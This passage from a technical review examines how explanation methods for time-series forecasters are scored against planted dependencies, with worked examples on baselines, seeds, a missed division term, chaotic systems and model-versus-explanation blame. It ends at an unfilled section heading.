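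Newer studies often use other generated datasets. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, tested seven methods on three of them, using a Transformer as the classifier. Their own method, TimePNS, favours inputs whose removal would change the prediction. The best method depended on the score:

| Dataset | Best AUPRC | Best AUP | Best AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | TimePNS, 0.75 | TimePNS, 0.92 | SGT, 0.43 |
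| LowVar | TimePNS, 0.92 | TimeX++, 0.81 | TimeX, 0.90 |
| FreqShapes | TimePNS, 0.86 | TimePNS, 0.76 | TimeX++, 0.64 |

On SeqComb-MV, TimePNS ranked the planted inputs far better than SGT, a gradient method with an AUPRC of 0.49, but TimePNS's AUR was only 0.32. AUR is an average importance, so this low value does not show that TimePNS overlooked more inputs than SGT. If a study reports only one of these scores, the choice of score can change which method appears better.

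These datasets are all for classifiers and mark where a pattern occurs. None tests whether a method can find an exact lag in a forecasting equation.

### Comparing the score with random guessing

Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, argues that every causal discovery test should report how well random guessing would do. If a method picks pairs at random, its expected scores are

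expected precision = planted pairs ÷ candidate pairs

expected recall = reported pairs ÷ candidate pairs

Petersen illustrates this with five variables, where 8 of the 10 possible links exist. Random graphs with 7 links had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, which would look respectable in a results table. The effect depends only on the share of possible links that exist, not on the size of the graph.

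In the example with 120 candidates, random guessing has an expected precision and recall of 0.05 under the exact rule. The method's 0.50 is ten times as high, and a random guess of six pairs would get three or more right only about once in 750 tries. If only the series has to match, the method's precision is 0.83 and its recall is 1, since it reported all six series and five are in the equation. These are the best scores in the table of matching rules, but they are no evidence that the method works, because a random guess of six series would score the same.

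For more complicated scores, a program can simulate random guessing. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) draws a random graph for every run, with as many links as the tested method reported, and gives the share of runs in which the random graph scores at least as well as the method. Ismail and colleagues shuffled the importances among the cells of a graded map. Shuffling keeps the values the same, so it also works for AUP and AUR.

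### Several data seeds and several training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. A data seed determines the noise in the series, and a training seed determines the forecaster's starting values. Changing only the data seed shows how much the score depends on one sample of noise, while changing only the training seed shows how much it depends on one training run. An experimenter could generate five datasets, train three forecasters on each and report how much the scores vary across datasets and across training runs.

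Comparing methods often takes more runs than people expect. Suppose recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, which can easily happen when a target has only a few planted pairs. With five independent runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.13, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs per method, the standard error is 0.06. Testing both methods on the same datasets and forecasters usually makes the comparison more precise.

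Error bars reflect only the factors that the experimenter varied. Ferdous and Gani used ten data seeds for each network but kept the link strengths fixed, so, as they point out, their standard deviations reflect differences in the noise and not in the equations.

### Choosing settings without the answer key

Tuning any setting against the ground truth inflates the score, as it does with the penalties of a learned binary mask. Ferdous and Gani tuned most of their methods this way, with up to 30 trials for each network and type of data. They tuned on one dataset and reported results on ten others, so the settings could not be fitted to the noise in the test data. But the tuning and test data came from the same network, and they tuned for the F1 score against that network. Ferdous and Gani say that this makes the reported scores "optimistic". It may also distort the ranking, because two of the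 eight methods had no settings to tune.

The ground truth can also affect the scores less directly, through a method's settings. In the test with the hand-written function, Crabbé and van der Schaar allowed their mask to cover at most 5% of the inputs, which was exactly the share that mattered. They justify the limit by showing that the error stops falling near 5%, which a user could observe without the ground truth. Still, the limit kept the mask from marking too many inputs, and the other methods had no such limit.

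One way to set a cut-off that also works on real data is to add series of pure noise before training the forecaster, then use the highest importance any noise input receives. In the example with 120 candidates, two noise series add 40 cells. If the 114 unplanted cells behave like noise, each has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring higher than all 40, so about three false pairs would remain on average. With six noise series, the average falls to just under one. The cut-off does not protect against harder decoys, such as indirect causes or copies of the true cause.

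## Why division was missed, and which other nonlinear forms are hard

In Kurochkin's nonlinear system, the equation for X4 divides one series by another:

X4(t) = X3(t − 80) ÷ (20 + X2(t − 40)) + noise(t)

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Kurochkin reported that none of the four networks detected the division, so the input that the mask missed was presumably X2, which is in the denominator. The constants in the equation suggest that the mask missed it because X2 hardly changes X4. This is a simpler explanation than neural networks being unable to learn division or masks being unable to find it.

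### How much the denominator contributes

A term's variance share is the fraction of the target's variance that the term contributes. Kurochkin does not report variance shares, so the figures below are rough estimates calculated from the published equations, assuming that different series, and the same series at different lags, are independent.

X0 combines a wave of variance 0.25 with noise of variance 1, so its variance is 1.25. X1 combines two waves with a total variance of 1 and noise of variance 1, which gives 2. X2 is the sum of two products of X0 and X1 at different lags, plus noise of variance 1. When independent series average zero, the variance of their product is the product of their variances:

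variance of X2 ≈ 1.25 × 2 + 1.25 × 2 + 1 = 6

X3 is X2 times X1, minus five times the sine of X0, plus a little noise. The sine of X0 has a variance of about 0.46:

variance of X3 ≈ 6 × 2 + 25 × 0.46 + 0.01 ≈ 23.5

The standard deviation of X2 is √6, or about 2.45, so the denominator mostly stays between 15 and 25. In that range, a first-order expansion is accurate to within about 6%. It replaces the curve 1 ÷ (20 + X2) with a straight line:

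X3 ÷ (20 + X2) ≈ X3 ÷ 20 − (X3 × X2) ÷ 400

| Part of X4 | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator alone, X3 ÷ 20 | 23.5 ÷ 400 = 0.0588 | 84% |
| Effect of the denominator, (X3 × X2) ÷ 400 | 23.5 × 6 ÷ 160,000 = 0.0009 | 1.3% |
| Noise | 0.0100 | 14% |

A forecaster that treats the denominator as a constant 20 can reach a mean squared error of about 0.0109. Using X2 would lower the error only to 0.0100. Kurochkin's test therefore confounds division with a weak effect, so a method could fail it without having trouble with division.

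The expansion also shows that X2 affects X4 almost entirely through a product with X3. A straight line in X2 captures more than 90% of the variation in 1 ÷ (20 + X2), so the relationship the networks had to learn was closer to a weak product than to a division.

The mask's penalty is too small to explain the miss by itself. Kurochkin's loss adds 0.0005 for each input the soft mask keeps. If a network had learned the denominator, removing X2 would typically change the forecast by about 0.02, over thirty times the penalty. So either the networks never learned to use X2, or 20 steps of fitting the mask were too few to identify it.

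The linear cases suggest that X2's weak effect was not the only reason it was missed. Kurochkin drew their coefficients uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, with noise of variance 1, and attributes many of the misses to low coefficients. A quarter of such coefficients are smaller than 0.1 in size, and the stacked TCN missed about a quarter of the dependencies. If it missed mainly the weakest ones, it found links whose removal would raise the lowest possible error by only about 2%, whereas leaving out X2, the denominator of X4, raises it by 9%. Relative to the noise, X2 would then be a stronger input than some that the same type of network found, but it acts only together with X3, while those inputs acted on their own.

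### Strength, lag and luck in the other series

If weak effects are the main problem, they should also explain the dependencies missed elsewhere in the system. The table gives approximate variance shares for all four targets and the number of dependencies found with each network. The layerwise network is a TCN with attention in each layer, and the bidirectional network reads the window in both directions.

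| Target | Planted terms and variance shares | Longest lag | Default | Layerwise | Stacked | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | Two products, 42% each | 100 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| X3 | Product 51%, sine 49% | 150 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| X4 | Numerator 84%, denominator 1.3% | 80 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| X5 | Products 79%, 13% and 7% | 270 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

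X5 fits the explanation well. Three networks gave two correct pairs and no false ones, as expected if they had learned only the strongest product. The stacked TCN gave five correct pairs. The three products have two inputs each, so at least one of the five must come from the weakest product. A share of 7% was therefore enough for that network, while 1.3% was not.

However, the weaker products in X5 also have longer lags. The strongest uses lags 10 and 20, the middle one 110 and 120, and the weakest 210 and 270. A network that cannot reach far enough back would produce the same scores. The bidirectional TCN gives some evidence against this, because it found all three dependencies of X3, including one at lag 150, but only two of the six in X5. Lag does not explain the result for X4, since the denominator has a shorter lag (40) than the numerator (80).

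X3 does not fit, because two networks found nothing even though its two terms are about equally strong and there is almost no noise. The lag of 150 may have been too long for them. That would not explain why they missed the sine term, which uses X0 at lag 100, because both networks found a dependency at lag 100 in X2. The sine of X0 also has a correlation of about 0.9 with X0 over the range that X0 covers, so even a linear regression would have detected the term.

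A failed training run, or a failed fit of the mask, is a more likely explanation. Training depends especially on luck when a network has to learn a product. For a × b, using a doesn't reduce the error until the network also uses b, so the error can stay flat for a long time, and the starting values affect whether it ever falls.

### When division really is hard

The slope of a ÷ b with respect to b is −a ÷ b². With a = 1, the slope is −0.0025 when b is 20, −1 when b is 1, and −100 when b is 0.1. The quotient has a pole at b = 0, so its value and slope grow without limit as b approaches zero. Denominators near zero therefore produce a few enormous values, which dominate the squared error and make training unstable.

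In Kurochkin's equation, the denominator falls below 10 in about one step in a thousand and is unlikely to reach zero in 100,000 steps. Poles are therefore a poor explanation for the result on X4.

Zero denominators are a more serious problem for networks that divide internally, because a denominator can pass through zero during training even if it never does in the real system. *Informed Equation Learning* (2021) points out that the early layers can give division and logarithms values that these operations cannot handle.

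*Informed Equation Learning* adds that forcing those values into the permitted range is a poor solution because it changes the equation the network is supposed to reveal.

Recent work still reports the problem. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) describes networks built from ratios of polynomials as tricky to train, because poles can appear during training and make the gradients explode. One solution is to keep the denominator positive by construction. *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (2026) reports that even a single division can harm training, and replaces it with a smoother calculation based on logarithms and exponentials.

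An ordinary TCN has no such division units. It only has to approximate the quotient over the range in the data, which is much easier if the denominator stays away from zero. *Understanding Diffusion Models via Ratio-Based Function Approximation with SignReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, under this condition, a network with at most 71 weights can compute a quotient exactly. That network uses a special activation function whose formula contains a ratio, so a standard network would need more weights and would only approximate the quotient. Still, Kurochkin's networks probably did not fail for lack of capacity.

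### Choosing two inputs and dividing them

The best evidence that division is inherently hard comes from neural arithmetic, a field that builds small network units for exact calculation. Many of these units turn multiplication into addition by taking logarithms, so a weight of 1 multiplies by an input, −1 divides by it and 0 ignores it. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021), by Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, lists weak modelling of division as a known flaw of the first such unit, from 2018. Later designs add safeguards against extreme values, and *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) still uses one, a limit on how large the values can get.

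Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, gave such units ten numbers and the result of dividing one of them by another. The unit had to work out which two numbers mattered, and in which order. A forecaster has a similar task when it must find a numerator and a denominator among many lags. The researchers ran each unit 225 times, with 25 starting points for each of nine ranges of input values. A run counted as a success only if the squared error stayed below 0.00001 on values outside the training range. An improved version of an existing unit succeeded in 85.3% of runs, and their own new unit in 91.6%.

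Failure depended heavily on the input values. When the inputs ranged from −50 to 50 or from −100 to 100, every run failed for all three types of unit. When given only the two relevant inputs, two of the three types always succeeded on the same ranges. These two types could therefore learn to divide, but not while also having to select the relevant inputs.

Wide input ranges were only part of the cause of the failures. With ten inputs between 10 and 100, two of the three types of unit succeeded in every run, although the third mostly failed. Inputs of mixed sign were a particular problem, and one unit performed poorly on them even when no value was close to zero.

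These results do not apply directly to Kurochkin's test. Mistry and colleagues used a far stricter success criterion than a forecaster needs on noisy data, and Kurochkin's denominator stayed between 15 and 25, so it never changed sign. But Kurochkin's test was harder in another way, because its window contained 1,620 candidate inputs instead of ten. A forecaster could well fail on a version of the X4 equation whose denominator comes close to zero, for the reasons that Mistry and colleagues found.

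### Methods that recover a written division

Equation learning is used to find the formula behind the data instead of a list of inputs. In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) built a network from recognisable operations, such as sines, products and, in the last layer, divisions. They kept training stable by allowing only positive denominators. If a denominator falls below a threshold, the division unit outputs zero and a penalty is added to the loss. The threshold shrinks during training, so the unit gradually becomes a true division.

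They tested it on 10,000 points from this formula, with noise of standard deviation 0.01:

y = sin(π × x₁) ÷ (x₂² + 1)

The network recovered the formula in all ten runs. Ordinary neural networks never found it, but they also predicted y down to the noise level and failed only when inputs fell outside the training range. An ordinary network can therefore learn a division well enough to forecast, which is all an explanation method needs.

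This worked partly because the denominator's effect is large relative to the noise. Here the denominator contributes only about 4% of the variance of y, but the standard deviation of that contribution is about 0.11, eleven times the noise. In the X4 equation, the denominator's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.03, less than a third of the noise.

Another approach removes the division by multiplying it out. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, applied this to a standard model of an enzyme reaction, where x is the concentration of a substance and x′ its rate of change:

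x′ = 0.6 − 1.5x ÷ (0.3 + x)

Multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x and rearranging gives an equation with no division:

x × x′ = 0.18 − 0.9x − 0.3x′

SINDy-PI uses regression to find the few terms that matter in a list of candidates. Nobody knows in advance which term belongs on the left side of the equation, so SINDy-PI tries each candidate there and keeps the equation that is both short and accurate. On the enzyme model, it tolerated over 100,000 times as much measurement noise as an earlier method that searched for all the terms at once.

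The same step turns the X4 equation, apart from its noise, into

X3(t − 80) = 20 × X4(t) + X4(t) × X2(t − 40)

so the search for a denominator becomes a search for a product. The candidate list has to include that product, however, and 1,620 inputs form about 1.3 million pairs. This approach is practical for a few series with short lags, but much less so for Kurochkin's system.

*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) improves on these methods by training its network with complex numbers, which allows it to learn denominators reliably by gradient descent, even close to a pole. None of these methods explains a trained forecaster, but they show that the data can contain enough information to recover a division. When an explanation method misses a division, the task was therefore not necessarily impossible.

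### A fairer test of division

To test division, an experimenter should make the denominator matter. Suppose a numerator A, which averages zero, is divided by c + B, where B also averages zero and is independent of A. The variance that B contributes, relative to the variance from A alone, is then roughly

(standard deviation of B ÷ c)²

With the variance of 6 from Kurochkin's X2, this gives 1.5% for c = 20 and 24% for c = 5. The rule becomes unreliable when the denominator gets close to zero. The next table compares it with the exact value when B is spread evenly over a fixed range and has a variance of 6:

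| Denominator | Range of the denominator | Rule of thumb | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + B | 15.8 to 24.2 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 + B | 5.8 to 14.2 | 6% | 7% |
| 5 + B | 0.8 to 9.2 | 24% | 64% |

If B were normally distributed, 5 + B would be negative in about 2% of steps and sometimes almost zero, and the variance of the quotient would be infinite. The experimenter therefore has to limit the range of B.

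A reasonable compromise is to spread B evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, so that 5 + B stays between 2.5 and 7.5. If A has variance 1, three equations then allow a fair comparison:

Division: Y(t) = A(t − 3) ÷ (5 + B(t − 5)) + noise(t)

Product: Y(t) = A(t − 3) × (0.220 − 0.049 × B(t − 5)) + noise(t)

Sum: Y(t) = 0.220 × A(t − 3) − 0.049 × B(t − 5) + noise(t)

The three equations differ only in how B acts. In each, A contributes a variance of about 0.048 and B about 0.005. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, B accounts for 9% of the variance, and leaving it out triples the lowest possible error, from 0.0025 to about 0.0076.

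If a method misses B in the sum, the product and the division, the effect is too weak for it to detect. If it finds B only in the sum, it has trouble with inputs that act jointly. Only a method that finds B in the sum and the product but misses it in the division has a problem with division itself.

Even here, a straight line in B captures 92% of the variation in 1 ÷ (5 + B), so the division still resembles a product. Widening the denominator's range to 0.8 to 9.2 lowers this to 67%. The wider range tests the curved part of the division more severely but also brings in the extreme values, so a sensible approach is to start with the narrow range and widen it in steps.

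The experimenter should also swap the lags of A and B in half of the runs, so that a preference for certain lags is not mistaken for a problem with denominators. The data file should contain B rather than 5 + B, so that a baseline of zero is an ordinary value.

### Other forms, ranked by what hides them

Nonlinear dependencies can be hard to find for different reasons. The table leaves out the noise and uses independent inputs A, B and S with mean 0 and variance 1, except that B in the division is limited as above. The last column gives the share of Y's variance that a perfect forecaster could predict from the listed input alone.

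| Form | Equation for Y | Input | Correlation with Y | Predictable from this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sine | sin(A) | A | 0.92 | 100% |
| Threshold | 1 if A is above 2, otherwise 0 | A | 0.36 | 100% |
| Fast sine | sin(3A) | A | 0.05 | 100% |
| Square | A² | A | 0 | 100% |
| Product | A × B | A | 0 | 0% |
| Division | A ÷ (5 + B) | B | 0 | 0% |
| Switch | A if S is positive, otherwise B | S | 0 | 0% |

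**Sines.** A sine is almost a straight line if its input stays within the rising part of the wave, but linear methods gradually stop detecting it as the input covers more of the wave. Ferdous and Gani tested a mild case by replacing a square root with a sine and leaving everything else unchanged. The F1 score of DYNOTEARS fell from 0.99 to 0.88, and the average number of errors per network rose from 0.11 to 1.14. Three of the nine networks averaged between 2.2 and 3.0 errors, and the other six averaged at most 1.1.

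**Squares and other even functions.** An even function, such as a square, gives the same output for an input and its negative, so linear methods miss it. Ferdous and Gani give this as the main reason for the very low scores on their other set of equations, which included squares and cosines. The untuned linear methods scored 0.08 or 0.09 on that set, slightly below the 0.10 of a regression with a random causal order. Squares are much easier for a neural network, because A alone is enough to predict A².

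**Products and divisions.** One input may be useless alone, as in the product of A and B at the start, so any procedure that adds inputs one at a time can overlook it. Products can still be identified, though. X2 in Kurochkin's system consists of two products and noise, and three of the four networks led to a perfect score on it.

A dependency that involves a threshold is harder for an explanation method to detect than for a forecaster to learn. The output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing A with its average changes the output only when A is above 2, which happens in about 2.3% of windows. Explaining 20 windows would probably miss the dependency, but about 230 out of 10,000 would show it. A's average importance would still be small, so it helps to report the largest importances as well.

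**Switches.** In the example, A and B each have a correlation of 0.5 with Y, but S has none. A forecaster that averages A and B explains half of the variance, so it looks reasonably accurate, yet a correct explanation of it would leave out S. An experimenter can check for this by computing the lowest possible error with and without S, which here are 0 and 0.5 before adding noise. The answer key should also include S.

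### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly, which makes long-range forecasts impossible. One-step forecasts can still be very accurate, and chaos can help an explanation method by keeping the series from settling into a constant value or a repeating cycle, as in the logistic map.

The greater difficulty is that past values of one series can replace the other series as inputs. Takens' theorem states that, under general conditions, enough past values of a single series determine the state of a deterministic system. A forecaster may then predict x from past values of x alone, even though the equation for x contains y and z. An explanation that correctly showed this would score badly when compared with the equation.

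*CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven causal discovery methods could find which variables influence which in thousands of generated systems. The simplest group consists of 59 chaotic systems with three variables each, simulated for 1,000 steps from ten starting points. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On these systems, the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.51 without noise, and adding noise raised the best score only to 0.53.

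The AUPRC on the systems without noise is no better than chance, although it is higher, at 0.67 to 0.70. In one of these systems, the Rössler oscillator, six of the nine possible links exist, so a random ranking would score about 0.67.

The next group joins up to ten such units into a network. The best AUROC was 0.69 without time lags and 0.55 with them. With lags, the AUPRC was between 0.20 and 0.23, and two methods at chance level (an AUROC of exactly 0.50) scored 0.20, so even the best method was barely better than guessing.

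The links between units in this group are linear, so complicated links do not explain the low scores. By default, the links also add no noise. If Z determines X exactly and X determines Y exactly, Z may predict Y as well as X does, so the data may not show which is the direct cause. Some methods may also have had unsuitable settings. Neural Granger causality, which infers links from trained forecasting networks, had an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50 in every experiment, about the 0.5 that a method gets by giving all links the same score.

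Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, is a useful middle step between small hand-written equations and such large collections. Its series form a ring, and each follows the same equation:

rate of change of Xᵢ = (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) × Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ + F

The constant F controls how chaotic the system is, and 8 is a common choice. Each series depends on itself and three neighbours, so a system of 20 series has 80 true links among 400 possible ones. The equation contains products, so averaging signed importances can partly cancel real effects.

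The equation has no lags, so the answer key lists the series but not the time steps. If the recording interval is long, an influence can pass from one neighbour to the next between measurements, and a good forecaster will then use series that are not in the equation. Shorter intervals reduce this problem.

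## Telling a faulty explanation from a model that never learned the dependency

When a planted dependency is missing from an explanation, either the explanation method overlooked it or the forecaster never used it. Take two independent series, A and B, with variance 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

Y(t) = A(t − 3) + 0.3 × B(t − 5) + noise(t)

Suppose training produces a forecaster that outputs A(t − 3) and ignores B. Its mean squared error is 0.34, while the noise floor (the lowest error the noise allows) is 0.25. Because it explains 75% of the variance of Y, out of a possible 81%, few people would suspect that anything is missing.

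The score of an explanation now depends on whether the answer key lists what is in the equation or what the forecaster uses:

| Reported pairs | Precision and recall against the equation | Precision and recall against the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| (A, 3) | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| (A, 3), (B, 5) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

When scored against the equation, the correct explanation of this forecaster has a recall of only 50%. The explanation with the perfect score is wrong because it includes an input that the forecaster doesn't use.

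### Which answer key to use

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that explanations must be true to the model, not to the process that generated the data. The "blame problem" is not knowing whether the explanation or the model caused a bad score. It affects tests on data with a planted rule because it is hard to prove that the model learned that rule. In one such dataset, the answer key listed a feature as irrelevant for a cluster of points, although the trained network's nearest decision boundary relied on that feature.

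Tests that remove inputs also cannot separate a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If the prediction barely changes after the top-ranked inputs are removed, the explanation looks wrong, but the model's predictions may be unreliable because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. According to Akhavan Rahnama, only models simple enough to read directly avoid this problem.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also judge explanations against the model's behavior, but they still use generated data. They start with pictures of artificial birds assembled from parts, such as wings and a tail, and turn each bird's outline into a time series. To measure how much the wings matter to a classifier, they remove the wings from the picture, trace the outline again and record how much the classifier's output changes. They then use these changes as the reference for checking explanations. This reference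 is valid even for a weak classifier, which matters because theirs had an F1 score of only 0.63.

RISE, which hides random stretches of the series, scored highest of the five explanation methods, with a similarity of 0.52 to the key, where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP scored 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP did badly because it treats each time step as a separate input, and that the small set of background data they gave it may also have contributed.

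Even when the model is the standard, we still have to decide how to measure what it uses. The bird test removes one part at a time, so, like occlusion, it gives no credit to parts that can substitute for each other. In a test on tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead lowered each input by a hundredth of its range. This practically measures the slope, so it favored the plain gradient, which scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients. Setting the inputs to zero could have produced a different ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows more generally that three ways of measuring faithfulness to a model can rank the same explanations differently.

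One argument for scoring explanations against the known equation is that people want to understand the system it describes. An engineer who asks what heats a room has little use for an accurate explanation of a forecasting model that learned the wrong dependency. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, agree that such a score does not isolate the explanation method. They propose judging the model and the explanation as one system.

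They trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture. For one condition, the highlighted spot fell inside the area marked by radiologists in 11% of cases. Further training to move the explanations inside that area raised the rate to 58%, while further training to move them outside it lowered the rate to 3%. The network's accuracy hardly changed (its AUROC was 0.83 or 0.84 throughout), and the explanation method was the same each time.

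This shows that the model can determine the score, but not that the retrained networks relied on different parts of the X-ray. The additional training rewarded a change in the explanation itself, so a network might have learned to produce a different Grad-CAM picture while using much the same evidence.

A joint score for the forecaster and the explanation method is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a finished tool. But the experimenter has to test the two separately to show a developer which one needs repair.

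### Comparing the forecast error with the noise floor

*SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 forecasters with the theoretical optimum on generated data. In one test, the first series consists of random numbers and the second repeats it after a fixed delay. The forecaster sees 96 steps of both series and predicts the next 96. With a delay of 48 steps, the input already contains half of the second series' future values, and nothing else can be predicted. A perfect forecaster therefore removes a quarter of the total error across both series.

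| Forecaster | Error with a lag of 48 | Error with a lag of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical optimum | 0.727 | 1.017 |
| TimesNet | 0.752 | 1.045 |
| TSMixer | 0.753 | 1.045 |
| PaiFilter | 0.987 | 1.078 |
| PatchTST | 1.035 | 1.143 |

At lag 48, TimesNet and TSMixer clearly learned the link between the series. PaiFilter and PatchTST did not, because they forecast each series from its own past alone. No explanation method could find the planted lag in these two models, and an explanation that reports no link describes them correctly.

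The results for lag 5 are much less informative because the link helps predict only 5 of the 192 values, so ignoring it raises the best possible error by less than 3%, to about 1.045. TimesNet and TSMixer have exactly this error, but that is not enough to tell whether they learned the link. The experimenter would have to look at the error on the first five steps of the second series, which should be close to 0 if the forecaster learned the link and about 1 if it did not.

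Researchers who generate their own data can also compare forecasts with the signal before noise was added. In another test, Tan and colleagues made the variance of the noise ten times that of the signal. Against the noisy data, TimesNet had an error of 1.033 and PatchTST 1.086, a difference of 5%. Against the clean signal, their errors were 0.025 and 0.082. The signal's variance was about 0.1, so PatchTST had recovered little of the signal.

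An error above the noise floor shows that the forecaster has missed something, but not what it missed. In the example with A and B, a forecaster that uses B correctly but gives A a weight of 0.7 instead of 1 also has an error of 0.34. If no other input can replace B, a forecaster whose error is at the noise floor of 0.25 must be using B, so an explanation that leaves B out is wrong.

### Retraining without the planted input

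The experimenter can also remove B from the data, train a new forecaster and compare the errors. Without B, the lowest possible error is 0.34. If the original forecaster had an error of 0.25, it was getting information from B, because the new one can't do that well. If the original had an error of 0.34 and the new one does no worse, the original probably gained nothing from B.

Akhavan Rahnama objects that retraining brings back the blame problem, because the retrained model may not represent the original one. Suppose the original forecaster uses B, and the data also contain C, an exact copy of B. After B is removed, the retrained forecaster can use C and reach the same error of 0.25. B then looks useless, although the original forecaster depends on it.

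*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* separates retraining from tests of a fixed model for a similar reason. Retraining changes the model itself, so it tests whether this type of network can predict the data as well without B. That is useful when the original forecaster does not reach the floor. If another network reaches 0.25 with B and only 0.34 without it, the dependency can be learned, and the original forecaster failed to learn it.

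### Changing the input in the generator

A more direct test keeps the trained forecaster and changes its input. The experimenter replaces B at lag 5 in a window with a fresh value from the generator, leaves the other cells unchanged and compares the two forecasts. The average squared change is 0.18, twice the variance that B contributes, if the forecaster has learned the equation, and zero if it does not use B.

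This is occlusion with an ordinary value of B instead of a fixed baseline. Averaging over many windows makes it work for products too, as it does with gradients.

When B also drives other series, there are two ways to change its value. Replacing the single cell tests whether the forecaster reads that cell, but the new value may contradict the rest of the window. Running the generator again from that point keeps the window consistent, as when Miró-Nicolau and colleagues retraced the outline after removing a wing. But the forecast may then change because the series that B drives have changed, even if the forecaster never reads B. For a list of direct dependencies, it is best to change only the cell and to draw B independently of the other series.

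### Testing the explanation method on a white-box regressor

To test the explanation method, the experimenter can replace the forecaster with a hand-written function, called a white-box regressor. In the example, the function returns A(t − 3) + 0.3 × B(t − 5). It certainly uses both inputs, so if the explanation leaves out B, the explanation method is at fault.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ordered their experiments on dynamic masks by how many things could go wrong. They began with a white-box model, which needs no training and for which the correct explanation is known. They then trained a network on generated data, where the network may not have learned the rule. They ended with hospital records, where the correct explanation is also unknown.

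The white box was their sum-of-squares function, and the network learned from the data with a hidden state. The table compares the areas under the precision curve (AUP):

| Method | White box | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic mask | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.56 |

On the white box, nearly everything each method marked was correct. On the trained network, precision fell sharply for occlusion and integrated gradients. The network may have used inputs that the rule does not contain, or these two methods may explain a network less accurately than a sum of squares. The two experiments also used different data and rules, so the drop cannot be attributed to training alone.

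A cleaner comparison uses the generating equation as the white box. The experimenter runs the explanation method on the equation and on a forecaster trained on data from that equation, using the same windows and settings for both. Any difference in the score comes from the forecaster.

Passing a white-box test is only a minimum requirement because, as Akhavan Rahnama points out, a method that explains simple models accurately may still fail on the complicated ones it was designed for. White-box tests also need a definition of importance. For the function 2 × A − B, some benchmarks use the weights 2 and −1 in every window, while others multiply each weight by the input's value, so A gets no importance when its value is zero. The two definitions give the same list of inputs over many windows, but they can differ for a single window.

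### A result that changed with the model

Recent work on survival models, which estimate from a patient's history how likely an event such as death is by a given time, shows how hard it is to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) adapts Shapley values to these models. Its Kernel version replaces missing inputs with values from other patients, which can create histories that no real patient would have. Its Temporal version uses linear regression to predict each missing value from the previous time step.

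They generated 2,000 artificial patients with a biomarker that changes slowly, a treatment that starts at some point, a fixed risk factor and an irrelevant variable. They then trained two neural networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit, and compared each explanation with a ground truth:

| | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the Temporal version | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Error of the Kernel version | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
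| Error of random importances | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |
| Concordance index of the model | 0.713 | 0.796 |

The concordance index measures how often a model ranks two patients' risks in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The other rows give the root mean squared difference from the ground truth.

The Temporal version halved the error on DySurv but doubled it on Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random importances. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that the problem may be that Dynamic-DeepHit didn't learn the correlations in the data, rather than a fault in the explanation. They leave this for future work.

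One reason to doubt this is that Dynamic-DeepHit was the better predictor on these patients, although a good predictor can still miss a particular relationship. A stronger reason is that the ground truth seems to come from each trained model's own predictions, calculated as in the Temporal version but with missing values drawn from the true distribution. If so, anything Dynamic-DeepHit failed to learn is also missing from its ground truth and cannot explain the disagreement.

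The table also doesn't show that Dynamic-DeepHit is harder to explain in general. Even random importances have an error more than three times as large for this model, probably because its true importances are larger. Relative to this random control, the Kernel version did better on Dynamic-DeepHit than on DySurv.

Anokhina and colleagues also ran a white-box check, using a linear function with independent inputs. The Kernel version matched the exact Shapley values up to rounding, while the Temporal version had an error of about 0.05. They suggest that its regressions found relationships that were not there. The Temporal version therefore makes mistakes even when no trained network is involved, though this does not explain why it did well on DySurv.

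A test without ground truth would not have shown the advantage on DySurv. When Anokhina and colleagues removed the inputs that each version ranked highest, DySurv's predictions changed by 0.0213 in each case. They note that this test favours the Kernel version because both replace removed inputs in the same way. To find out what Dynamic-DeepHit learned, they could change a patient's earlier biomarker readings in the generator and check whether the model's predictions change.

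### Applying the checks to the missed denominator
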